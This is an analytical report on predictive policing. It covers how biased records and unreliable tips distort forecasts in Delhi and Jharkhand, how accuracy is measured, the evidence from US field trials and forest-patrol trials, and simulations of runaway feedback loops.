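### The judgement already in the records

Comparisons like these treat police records as the truth and score officers' guesses against them. But officers and call takers help produce those records, so their judgement affects both sides of the comparison.

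Delhi Police and a research institute of the Indian space agency began developing an earlier crime-mapping system for Delhi, the Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System (CMAPS), in 2015. It draws on emergency calls and the national database of police records, according to SFLC.in's *Tracing The Rise of Predictive Policing in India*. *Data in New Delhi's Predictive Policing System*, a 2020 paper by Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan, examines how these data are created. Narayan, who interviewed Delhi officers in 2017, describes the findings in The Polis Project's *Predictive policing and the construction of the criminal*.

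When someone calls the emergency number, a call taker chooses the category of the crime, which determines how the incident appears on the map. Some call takers told Narayan that people in poor areas are always fighting and asking police to intervene, and that women who report sexual harassment often want to teach a man a lesson. A call taker who believes this may record a serious complaint as a quarrel. The recorded location can also be wrong, because the address database works poorly for temporary settlements and colonies without standard addresses. At the police station, an officer who blames the victim may refuse to register a complaint.

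These choices can make a neighbourhood look more dangerous on a map than it is, because its residents rely on the emergency number while richer people do not call it, or safer than it is, because officers turn its victims away. Narayan's interviews show how such errors can arise, but not how many calls end up in the wrong category or place.

The street-crime study by Sriram and colleagues also relies on emergency calls. Only about 60% of its records had coordinates, so the researchers used a Google service to locate the rest from written descriptions. They dropped about 10% of the records because they found no location or one implausibly far from the police station. If addresses in informal settlements are harder to find, crimes against people who live there are more likely to be missing. Forecasts would then underestimate crime in those settlements, and the accuracy score would not show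 the error because those crimes would be missing from the test data too.

In Jharkhand, investigators decide which group carried out an attack, and the attack then counts as a sighting of that group. Suppose officers believe gang A controls a range of hills. They may attribute an unclaimed arson attack there to gang A, and the new sighting will match their belief. An expert map based on similar beliefs would look accurate even if another group had set the fire.

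Contrary evidence does not always correct such a belief. One policeman told Narayan that Muslim areas were responsible for crime in Delhi. When Narayan pointed out that these areas looked free of crime on the police's own recent maps, the policeman replied that the residents committed crimes in richer areas and kept their own areas quiet to avoid police attention. By that reasoning, his view would be supported whether the maps showed many crimes in Muslim areas or none. If officers with such a belief supply the inputs to a forecast, the belief gets a numerical weight, and a commander who sees only the finished map cannot recognise it.

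### How a tip goes wrong

A tip can be wrong even when the officer who records it has no bias. The informant may not have seen the group, may have a reason to lie, or may be describing where the group was last week. Neither the Jharkhand study nor the Delhi study measured how often these things happen, so the effects on forecasts described below are inferred.

An informant paid for each report has a reason to report often and to pass on rumours. One paid only when police find the group has a reason to wait until the information is certain, by which time the group may have moved. Either arrangement can produce useful tips, but they call for different amounts of trust, and the Jharkhand model gives every tip the same number of points.

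A villager in a land dispute could falsely tell police that a rival's hamlet is sheltering an armed group. Repeated false reports from a feud make the error larger because they are about the same hamlet each time, whereas honest mistakes tend to be spread across different places and partly cancel out over many tips.

An armed group can threaten villagers into silence or into sending police the wrong way. If a valley produces no tips, the group may be absent, or the valley may be where people are most afraid. Police can also cause errors by pressuring detainees, who may name any plausible place to end the questioning. In the worst case, the group plants a tip to draw a patrol into an ambush.

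**Age.** The Jharkhand model ignores tips more than ten days old. But Sriram and colleagues dated each tip from when the intelligence became available, which may be later than when someone saw the group. A report that took a week to reach the police could affect the map until the sighting was 17 days old.

Two tips about the same place are strong evidence only if the informants learned about the group separately. Suppose the chance that a group is in a certain valley is 5%. An informant there would report the group 60% of the time if it were present and 10% of the time if it were not. One report raises the chance to 24%. A second report from an equally reliable and independent informant raises it to about 65%. If the second person is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 24%.

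The Jharkhand model adds a point for a second tip even if both tips began with the same shepherd. In the earlier worked example, one tip outside the marked land gave its circle about 12% of the final forecast. A second tip naming the same place would raise that to about 20%. The study describes no check for a common source. Its two published diary entries give the size of each party and its position relative to villages, a school or a stream, but not how the informant knew or whether the informant's earlier reports had proved correct.

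Whether the model gives tips too much weight depends on how often they are right. Leaving aside past sightings nearby, a 12% share would be about right if the group turned out to be inside one such circle in eight. That share would direct far too much attention to the places informants name if only one tip in thirty were correct, and would be too low, wasting good information, if half were. Police can rarely check how often tips are right, because they seldom learn where the group was.

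### When officers know more than the records

The case for using officers' knowledge is strongest when a forecast has few past events to work from. The Delhi records contained tens of thousands of crimes, so the model could find most hot spots without officers' help. In Jharkhand, there were only 96 sightings of three groups over three and a half years. A rule such as "they avoid the camps" draws on years of officers' experience and could not be established from those sightings alone.

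On search area, the expert map helped least with gang C, although on distance it did as well for gang C as for the others. Gang C had the fewest sightings, so the map should have helped most there if scarce data alone explained its benefit. Seventeen sightings are too few to settle the question. When data are scarce, officers' knowledge is more valuable if it is correct, but it is also harder to check.

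Officers can also know about a change before it appears in any record. Sriram and colleagues' examples from Delhi are new construction sites, new bus stops, broken lighting and altered traffic, which would affect a forecast only after several crimes had happened there. Three patrol officers told the researchers that they watch for festivals that draw crowds, people recently released on bail, and dimly lit roads. The forecasting model treats a busy road as open ground, but the officers said that at a metro station with several exits, an offender can escape across one while they are still trying to reach the other side.

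The head of the Delhi control room said the police already combine data with local knowledge. Software lists areas with many emergency calls, and district commanders adjust the list before the control room positions its vehicles. Delhi had recently given control of the vehicles to individual police stations and then returned it to the centre. The centre could make better use of past data, but local information was harder to include.

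Fresh information seems to add little for ordinary street crime. The researchers found that leaving the model without new data for up to eight weeks reduced its accuracy only slightly. The patrol officers estimated that 70 to 75% of street-crime locations stay the same over time. Sriram and colleagues call this belief not entirely true, but on their own maps about 90% of the cells in the highest category stayed there from one update to the next. The figures are not directly comparable, because a forecast based on a year of data will change slowly even when individual crimes move around, but the officers' estimate does not look exaggerated.

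Armed groups can change their behaviour much faster. The Jharkhand researchers suggest recording signs such as an unexpected market closure or empty streets at an unusual hour, which might show that a group is near before anyone reports seeing it. An officer may also learn that a bridge has washed away, that a new camp has blocked a route, or that a group's leader has surrendered. News of a surrender is especially important now that most of the groups have gone, because someone has to tell the analyst to stop mapping a group that no longer exists.

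## Testing whether the forecast is good enough to act on

After a force combines past sightings with its officers' knowledge, it still has to test how often the resulting map is right. How accurate the map needs to be depends on what officers will do with it and on how accuracy is measured, since the same map can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Four ways to score a map

The hit rate is the share of marked places where the predicted event happens in the stated period. It matters most to people who live in marked places, because they are affected by false alarms. But it depends heavily on how common the event is and how many places the forecast marks. Gang A can be in only one box of the Jharkhand grid at a time, so if police mark the most likely 80 boxes (500 square kilometres), the hit rate cannot exceed 1 in 80, however good the model is. The hit rate also leaves out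 events that happen outside the marked places.

The capture rate is the share of all events that fall inside the marked area. Marking more land can raise it, so researchers usually divide it by the share of the total area marked to get the prediction accuracy index. A forecast that captures 10% of crimes in 2% of a city scores 5, while one that marks places at random scores about 1.

The index depends on where the map's boundary is drawn. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of one algorithm in Maidstone, a police division in the English county of Kent, and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. The algorithm captured 9.8% of crimes in Maidstone, about twice the 4.7% it captured in Los Angeles, but the index was 85 in Maidstone and only 3.5 in Los Angeles. The Maidstone division is more than ten times larger and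 its crime is more concentrated in a few places, so it has far more land that any sensible forecast would leave unmarked.

The index for gang A also falls when the comparison area is smaller. On 19 of the 48 days that the researchers scored, or 40%, the gang was within the 500 square kilometres that the forecast ranked highest. That area is 0.6% of Jharkhand, which gives an index of about 63. It is 9% of the 5,500 square kilometres over which police knew the gang to move, which gives an index of about 4. The lower figure is fairer, because no commander would have looked for the gang far outside its known range.

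The Jharkhand study's main measure, search area, doesn't require anyone to choose how much land to mark. It is given in square kilometres, so a commander can compare it with the number of officers available. But the calculation assumes that the group stays in place while police search the boxes from most to least likely, and that searchers notice the group when they reach it. It also counts steep forested ridges the same as flat farmland, and ignores how close a wrong box is to the group.

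Sriram and colleagues also measured the distance from the marked land to the gang's true location, because the size of the search area doesn't show how close a forecast came. At gang A's 34th sighting, the search area was smaller than at its 29th, but the highest-ranked places were much further from the gang. At the 29th, many of the marked places were within 20 kilometres of the gang. The researchers reasonably see some value in this, because a camp near the marked land could be put on alert. But a circle with a radius of 20 kilometres covers more than 1,250 square kilometres, and a search party that far away in hilly forest would still not have found the gang.

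### What the Jharkhand test found

For the 48 sightings of gang A that the researchers scored, the search areas were as follows.

| Search area | Sightings of gang A | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 sq km | 19 | 40% |
| 500 to 1,000 sq km | 14 | 29% |
| Above 1,000 sq km | 15 | 31% |

At one of these sightings, the 13th, the search area was over 5,000 square kilometres, so the forecast would have saved almost no work.

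The test was fair in that each map used only sightings from before the day on which the researchers scored it, as a working forecast would. Search areas tended to shrink as the records grew, so the later maps were probably better than the table suggests. But the officers whose advice shaped the expert map had been pursuing these groups during the same period, so their rules may fit these sightings better than new ones.

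Forty-eight sightings is also a small sample. If the sightings were independent, the true capture rate for the most likely 500 square kilometres could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 54%. Sightings close together in time and place are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The test also lacks a simple baseline. The researchers compared the full forecast only with versions of itself that left out one of its two maps. They do not report how often the gang would have been inside 500 square kilometres of plain circles drawn around its last few locations. A commander could draw those circles with a compass, so the model is worth using only if it does better. Mohler and colleagues did make such a comparison. Trained analysts in Los Angeles and Kent spent between an hour and a half and four hours a day choosing boxes, and captured about as many crimes as a map that ranked boxes by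 the number of crimes in the past seven days. The algorithm captured more crimes than either the analysts or the map.

The most serious weakness is that only 48 of the 1,305 days in the records, fewer than 4%, can be scored. The most likely 500 square kilometres would have contained gang A on 1.5% of all days if the forecast had been wrong on every unscored day, and on 98% if it had been right on all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but there is no way to narrow the range from the records.

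The forecast may well do worse on unseen days, because the records contain no locations for quiet days and police meet a group by chance only in the places they go (see the next section). If the most likely 500 square kilometres contained gang A on 10% of the unseen days, the rate over all days would be 11% rather than 40%.

Finally, the method was tested on old records, and no patrol took the map into the forest. Sriram and colleagues suggest using the map to alert nearby camps and refine the daily task sheets that tell patrols where to look. They argue that narrowing the focus to 500 or 1,000 square kilometres is significant for forces that have many troops and face groups able to roam over tens of thousands of square kilometres. This is a reasonable case for trying the method, but weak evidence for acting on the map on any particular day.

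### The chance that a patrol reaches the group

A patrol covers much less than 500 square kilometres. Suppose one patrol covers 10 square kilometres in a day, chosen at random from the likeliest 500, and that the forecast is as accurate on that day as it was on the scored days. The chance that the patrol covers the gang's location is

(19 ÷ 48) × (10 ÷ 500) = 0.396 × 0.02 = 0.8%

or about 1 in 126. The same calculation for other amounts of ground gives:

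| Ground covered in a day | Chance of covering gang A's location |
|---|---|
| 10 sq km anywhere in the gang's known range, without a forecast | 0.2% |
| 10 sq km within the likeliest 500 | 0.8% |
| 100 sq km within the likeliest 500 | 8% |
| All of the likeliest 500 sq km | 40% |

The forecast makes the patrol about four times as likely to be in the right place, which helps a commander with few officers. But if each day's chance were independent, a patrol that went out every day for a month would have only about a 21% chance of covering the gang's location at least once.

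These figures are rough. A commander would not choose the 10 square kilometres at random, and a good tip or a clear peak in the map could raise the chance several times over. The chance could also be lower, because the forecast may be less accurate on days not used to build it, and a patrol can pass within a few hundred metres of a camp in thick forest without noticing it.

Anyone a patrol meets is therefore almost certain to have nothing to do with the gang. At the average density of West Singhbhum district, about 2,100 people live in 10 square kilometres. Forest land is emptier, so this estimate assumes only 500. The police diaries describe parties of up to 20 people. A 0.8% chance that 20 gang members are present averages out to 0.16 members per patrol, or about one for every 3,200 residents. At the district's average density, it is about one for every 13,000. Even on the rare day when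 the gang is in the patrol's area, its members are only about 4% of the people there, using the forest estimate.

Being on marked land is thus almost no evidence against a person. Officers need some other reason to suspect somebody, such as a visible weapon or a face that matches a warrant. Officers who expect to find the gang because the area is red on the map may read ordinary behaviour as confirmation, which the calculation does not justify.

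### Plainfield: a forecast that nobody followed

Patrols make crime forecasts hard to score. If officers visit a block marked by the forecast and no burglary happens, either the forecast was wrong or the officers deterred the burglar. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, unintentionally avoided this problem because they paid for forecasts from Geolitica (formerly PredPol) but hardly used them.

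*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), by the American news organisation The Markup, covers forecasts made between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The software produced about 80 a day, each naming a type of crime, a shift of just under 12 hours and a box of roughly 500 by 500 feet. Reporters dropped the 129 forecasts that coincided with a police visit and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports. They counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the right type happened in the box during the shift. To allow for errors in addresses, they enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet, which made forecasts more likely to count as correct.

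| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts without a police visit | 5,722 | about 10,100 |
| Hit rate | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes captured | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

Across all the crime types that the software forecast, it captured 34 of 336 reported crimes, or 10%.

A hit rate below 1% is partly a result of the number of boxes. If each crime could match only one forecast, even a perfect set of 5,722 forecasts for 139 robberies and assaults would have a hit rate of 2.4%. For burglary the maximum would be about 1.1%. The software reached roughly a quarter of the maximum for robberies and assaults and a tenth of the maximum for burglary. Gang A's forecast has a similar hit rate, because a 40% chance spread over 80 boxes is 0.5% per box, yet its capture rate was much higher. The low hit rates show mainly that both forecasts mark many places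 for very few events, but the hit rate is still the measure that matters for the officers and residents in those places.

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but its analysis did not calculate what share of crimes randomly placed boxes would have captured, which that comparison requires. Victims also report fewer than half of violent and property crimes to US police, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been unreported crimes. Counting those crimes is unlikely to make the forecast accurate, because it missed 93% of the burglaries people did report. The Markup's *investigation geolitica plainfield* makes the code and data public, so critics can repeat the analysis with different assumptions.

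Geolitica did not respond to several requests for comment on the findings. SoundThinking, which had hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the prediction model's source code or considered the model in the transaction. Police officers in Elgin, Illinois, had earlier doubted the forecasts. Geolitica warned them that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The same limit applies even more strongly to an armed group that police see once a month.

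Geolitica's website carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant who described a restaurant robbery 10 feet from a predicted location. With 80 boxes a day for most of a year, a few close matches are almost inevitable. A Plainfield captain told The Markup that he didn't know how the sergeant had reached his conclusion, and that he doubted the department had used the software much, if at all. Reporters also asked the 37 other police departments in an earlier investigation whether any arrest had come directly from a prediction, and none could name one.

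### Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia

An accurate forecast can still be useless if patrols that follow it achieve nothing, and only a field trial can show whether the patrols work. The three best-known trials took place in American cities between 2011 and 2016, and their results are weaker than sometimes claimed.

Mohler and colleagues compared the algorithm with human analysts on days when officers did not have the maps being scored. In two Kent divisions, the algorithm captured 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst. In Southwest Los Angeles, it captured 4.7%, compared with 2.1% for the analyst. Random boxes would have captured about 0.1% in Kent and 1% in Los Angeles. This is good evidence that the algorithm chose better boxes than the analysts.

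The field trial ran in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day the analyst and the algorithm each produced a map, and officers received one of the two, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days, counting each division's days separately.

The well-known 7.4% reduction in crime comes from an estimate of how daily crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from a comparison of the two kinds of day. On days with the algorithm's map, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. But the random draw did not determine how long officers spent in the boxes. They went when they had time, and they have more time on days with fewer calls. Quiet days could therefore have led to more patrolling, rather than the reverse.

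The published counts allow a more direct comparison.

| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The results under the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps hardly differ. Chance could also easily explain the difference in estimated effect per minute of patrol, although only the algorithm's effect was statistically significant on its own. The trial had no days without a map, so it can't rule out that patrols prevented some crime under both. But it does not show that following the algorithm prevented more crime than following the analysts. Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board. They disclosed these ties, which are a reason to want the trial repeated by people with no stake in the result.

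Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model and tried it in 2012. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND. Three districts received maps of 400-by-400-foot cells where the model predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. Three similar districts ran special operations based on ordinary maps of recent crimes. The evaluators found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in the districts with forecasts.

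The trial could not show whether the forecasts or the policing had failed. Commanders never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics. One command sent pairs of officers who ignored routine calls and asked residents about property crime, while the other let officers answer calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. The hours worked each month fell by more than 60% during the trial. In the first four months, property crime in the more active command fell 35% relative to its comparison districts, but this comparison covered only part of the trial and was made after the main result had shown no effect, and the drop did not last.

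The trial covered six districts, so it could have detected only a large effect. The evaluators also suspected that the forecasts added little to ordinary crime maps, because the marked cells barely changed from month to month. Police spent 6 to 10% less on operations in the districts with forecasts. This would be modest evidence for the method if the two groups of districts were otherwise alike.

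*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ways for officers to respond to a forecast. It randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Each day, the HunchLab software chose three cells of 500 by 500 feet in every district. In the first group, supervisors told officers about those cells at the start of the shift. In the second, a marked police car also patrolled the cells and did little else. The third group used an unmarked car instead, and the fourth had no access to the forecasts. The first phase covered property crime in the summer of 2015, and the second covered violent crime the following winter.

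In the districts without forecasts, where patrols could not have affected the score, the marked cells and the cells around them contained 13.9% of property crimes in 6.8% of the area, an index of about 2. The experiment put the software at a disadvantage, because it had to mark three cells even in quiet districts and rotated its choices slightly so that officers would not get bored. About 40% of shifts had no property crime anywhere in the district and about 70% had no violent crime, so every cell marked for that type of crime on those shifts was bound to be a false alarm.

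The marked cars were associated with a 31% reduction in the expected number of property crimes. The other two approaches showed no benefit. Districts without forecasts averaged about 14 property crimes each in the relevant areas over three months, so a 31% reduction would mean about four fewer crimes per district, with a car on duty eight hours a day. The researchers thought the reduction was probably too small to affect crime across a district, and reported that the tiny areas made it hard to achieve statistical power.

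CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, the US Justice Department's review, concluded that on balance the experiment did not have its intended effects. It also reported a statistically significant increase in violent crime in the districts where officers were only told about the marked places. There were only 24 violent crimes in the equivalent areas of all five comparison districts, so that increase deserves as much caution as the 31% reduction.

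Newer software may forecast better than these three systems did, but a force would need a trial of that software to know. All three trials measured success by whether crime fell, and none tested whether a forecast helps officers find people who are hiding.

### Searching forests without knowing the forecast

Rangers who look for poachers have a problem much closer to the one in Jharkhand. They search large forests on foot or by motorbike for people who avoid them, and they have few records from places they seldom visit. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a forecasting system called PAWS in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

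The researchers chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and classified them as high, medium or low risk. They then asked rangers to search areas of all three kinds without telling them which was which. Unlike in the Jharkhand test, the forecast could not influence the rangers' expectations, and searches of low-risk land could show whether the forecast was missing anything there.

| Trial | Forecast risk | Square kilometres searched | With signs of poaching | Finds per 100 km patrolled |
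|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 18 | 6 (33%) | 8 |
| | Medium | 21 | 5 (24%) | 16 |
| | Low | 10 | 2 (20%) | 16 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 36 | 17 (47%) | 9 |
| | Medium | 34 | 7 (21%) | 8 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 (8%) | 2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 (33%) | 13 |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 4 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast ranked the areas correctly every time when measured by the share of squares with signs of poaching. The last column, calculated from the published distances, shows a weaker result for the first trial. Rangers there walked about 4 kilometres in each high-risk square and less than 1.5 in each low-risk one, so they had more chance to find something in the high-risk squares. Per kilometre, they found no more there than elsewhere. Xu and colleagues suggest that rangers already had a sense of which areas were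 worth the effort. That may be true, but it means that hiding the forecast did not make the searches equal.

The Srepok trial gives much stronger evidence, the best in any of these studies, that a forecast can direct searchers to hidden activity in a forest. Rangers covered similar distances in all three kinds of area and found signs of poaching in a third of the high-risk squares and none of the low-risk ones. A second trial there in February and March 2019 gave a similar result.

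However, the rangers mostly found snares, which stay where poachers leave them. In the first month at Srepok, they removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. They also saw three groups of poachers but caught none. Xu and colleagues forecast risk over two or three months, during which poachers could come and go. The Jharkhand forecast predicts where people themselves will be on a single day, which is much harder, and success at Srepok doesn't show that it is possible.

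### The test to demand before use

The Jharkhand calculation is a sensible first step, since a model that fails on old records is not worth taking into the field. Before a force uses such a map to decide where to search, it should also require at least the following:

1. **A silent trial on new sightings.** The analyst fixes every setting in advance and stores each day's map with a time stamp, and nobody who plans patrols sees it. This prevents the forecast from influencing the sightings used to score it.
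2. **A comparison with simple alternatives that mark the same amount of land.** These should include circles around recent sightings and a map that officers draw without the model.
3. **A score for the area that the force can actually search.** If its parties can cover 50 square kilometres before the group is likely to move, the relevant figure is how often the group is in the likeliest 50. The Jharkhand results start at 500.
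4. **Blind searches of land with high, medium and low scores.** Parties should spend similar time and cover similar distances in each, and report every search, including those that find nothing.
5. **A pass mark agreed beforehand.** It should state the lowest acceptable capture rate and the largest acceptable number of false alarms for each success.
6. **Scoring by someone who neither built the model nor commands the patrols.**

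The blind searches need some changes when used for armed groups. Every search party must prepare for an attack whatever its area's score, so hiding the score should not make anyone less careful. It would also be wrong to search villages in low-scoring areas merely to test a model. The force can instead randomize the order of searches it already plans to make and hide the scores from the search parties. Because a patrol has less than a 1% chance of covering the group's location, a trial that counted only contact with the group would need more than 1,000 patrols for about ten successes. Counting fresh campsites and hidden supplies would produce results sooner, as counting snares did at Srepok, provided officers record how they attributed each one to the group.

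The silent trial takes longer. It needs about 90 sightings to estimate a capture rate of around 40% to within 10 percentage points either way. Police saw gang A about once every 26 days, so collecting 90 sightings of it would take more than six years. Pooling all three groups would reduce this to about three and a half years but would hide any differences between them. In Jharkhand, where few members of these groups remain at large, police could not now complete the trial. They could still use the map to choose between two valleys they would have patrolled anyway, but without a measured accuracy they could not use it to justify a search they would not otherwise have made.

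## How patrols shape the records behind the next forecast

In a silent trial, the people who plan patrols never see the forecast. Once commanders start using the map, patrols go to the marked places, and what they find there goes into the records used to make the next map. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much of the record comes from patrols, and on whether the people police are looking for respond by changing their behaviour.

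### Two areas with equal crime

Suppose two areas each have five incidents a week. By chance, police records start at 11 incidents for area A and 9 for area B. Each week, the patrol goes to the area with more recorded incidents and records all five incidents there. Nobody records the incidents in the other area.

| | Record for A | Record for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 9 | 55% |
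| After 1 week | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| After 5 weeks | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| After 10 weeks | 61 | 9 | 87% |

An analyst who checked the forecast against the records would conclude that it had been right every week, because every new recorded incident was in area A. If the two areas' starting records had been swapped, area B would have looked just as dangerous.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop. If residents of each area report two of its five weekly incidents whether or not police are there, the records after ten weeks stand at 61 and 29 incidents. If the forecast uses only those reports and ignores what patrols see, the totals are 31 and 29.

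PredPol's model came from the study of earthquakes, where this problem doesn't arise. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a point from earlier reporting: seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

### What the mathematics proves

Choosing patrols partly at random does not remove the feedback loop if an area's odds of being patrolled still rise with the number of incidents recorded there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the records of two areas as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer sees an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

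When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random level, and the likely range depends only on the starting records. If area A starts with 11 balls and area B with 9, area A's long-run share would usually be between a third and three-quarters. More years of data would not bring it closer to a half.

When the rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. If x is the share of balls belonging to area A, and the officer sees an incident on a fraction a of visits to A and b of visits to B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

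xa ÷ (xa + (1 − x)b)

This is smaller than x whenever a is smaller than b, so A's share tends to keep shrinking. In the paper's example, the rates are 10% and 11%, and the area with the lower rate ends up with no patrols.

That result describes the very long run. At rates of 10% and 11%, the records in this urn would have to grow about 17-billion-fold to move from an even split to nine to one, so no police force would reach that point. Removing old records speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues also ran a version with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round. The busier area should have received 57% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

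Those runs used only incidents that officers discovered. If residents' reports match the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's published algorithm, they found signs of a runaway loop even with many resident reports.

### Biased records in Oakland and Bogotá

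The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared the city's drug arrests with estimates of drug use. Lum and Isaac made the estimates by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that matched Oakland's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

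Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on arrest records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although estimated drug use was about equal. This disparity arose without feedback, because the algorithm was only reproducing where police had made arrests before. To test for feedback, they added 20% more recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The gap in predicted crime between targeted places and others grew steadily.

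The 20% was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study didn't use any forecasts that police had received. PredPol also said that it did not use drug offences or arrests. Another weakness is that the survey estimates show where drug users live, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that the loop would appear even if the starting data were representative. This defends the mechanism well but doesn't establish how strong the loop would be in a real city.

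Most ordinary crime records come from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. Feedback from patrols into the records is therefore less of a concern for burglary than for drug offences, but relying on public reports introduces another bias, because some communities report a smaller share of crimes than others.

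*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) measured the effect in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. A survey there had found that between 13% and 33% of victims reported the crime, depending on the district. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes, and had a PredPol-style model choose 50 hot spots a day, each one square kilometre.

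Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the survey but the lowest reporting rate, 13%, and the model placed only 20% as many hot spots there as it should have. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126% of the hot spots it should have. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hot spot. Simulated patrols did not affect the records, so differences in reporting caused all of the distortion.

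One way to correct for unreported crime is to divide each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues found that this brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number but often marked the wrong squares, because it raises the prediction for every square in a district by the same factor, even when more crimes went unreported in some squares than in others. A full correction would need reliable reporting rates for hundreds of small areas.

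### A loop that can change direction

A more recent simulation shows that the loop is less regular than in the urn model. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore from January 2019. They compared PredPol's model with kernel density maps based on either the past month or at least a year of records. They ran each method in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any crimes.

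Inequality in police numbers between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month density map, and in three with the longer-history density map. The Jharkhand model, with its memory of about 280 days, most resembles the longer-history map, so its map may drift more slowly than PredPol's. This is only an analogy, because Baltimore had more than 200,000 crime records over four years and Jharkhand had 96 sightings.

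PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it used data on all crimes. Inequality sometimes fell for a while as patrols moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. Semsar and colleagues confirm that patrols tend to concentrate, but show that the feedback loop does not always make an existing bias worse.

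All these simulations assume the strength of the loop instead of measuring it. Lum and Isaac added 20% to recorded crime in patrolled places. In the Baltimore simulation, each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime, and patrols never deterred anyone. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Bias in algorithms* (2022), assumed that a police visit makes detection five times as likely. Because these assumptions differ so much, the simulations can show what may go wrong but not how fast it would happen in a particular police force.

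### What the Los Angeles arrests can show

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) is the main reply based on real patrols. It compares arrests in the Los Angeles field trial on days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of arrests on both kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were similar or slightly lower with the algorithm's map.

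Arrests in the marked boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose them. Those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

The random choice of map makes this a good test of whether the algorithm immediately changed who was arrested. It was not a test of the feedback loop, for several reasons:

- The forecasts used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so arrests for other offences could not feed back into them as drug arrests did in Oakland.
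- The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions. If patrols gradually distorted the records, the distortion could affect both maps and disappear from the comparison.
- Bias that was equally strong under both maps would not show up, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge.
- They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public are arrests.

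Akpinar and colleagues also note that the research team had ties to PredPol. The result is still useful evidence against the claim that following an algorithm's map instead of an analyst's must immediately make arrests more racially unequal.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, comes closer to measuring the feedback loop between patrols and records. A large American police agency changed its PredPol settings in November 2019. The software kept generating boxes under the old settings, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare boxes that police received with similar boxes they didn't. Police presence prevented about three serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose, probably because officers noticed more of them.

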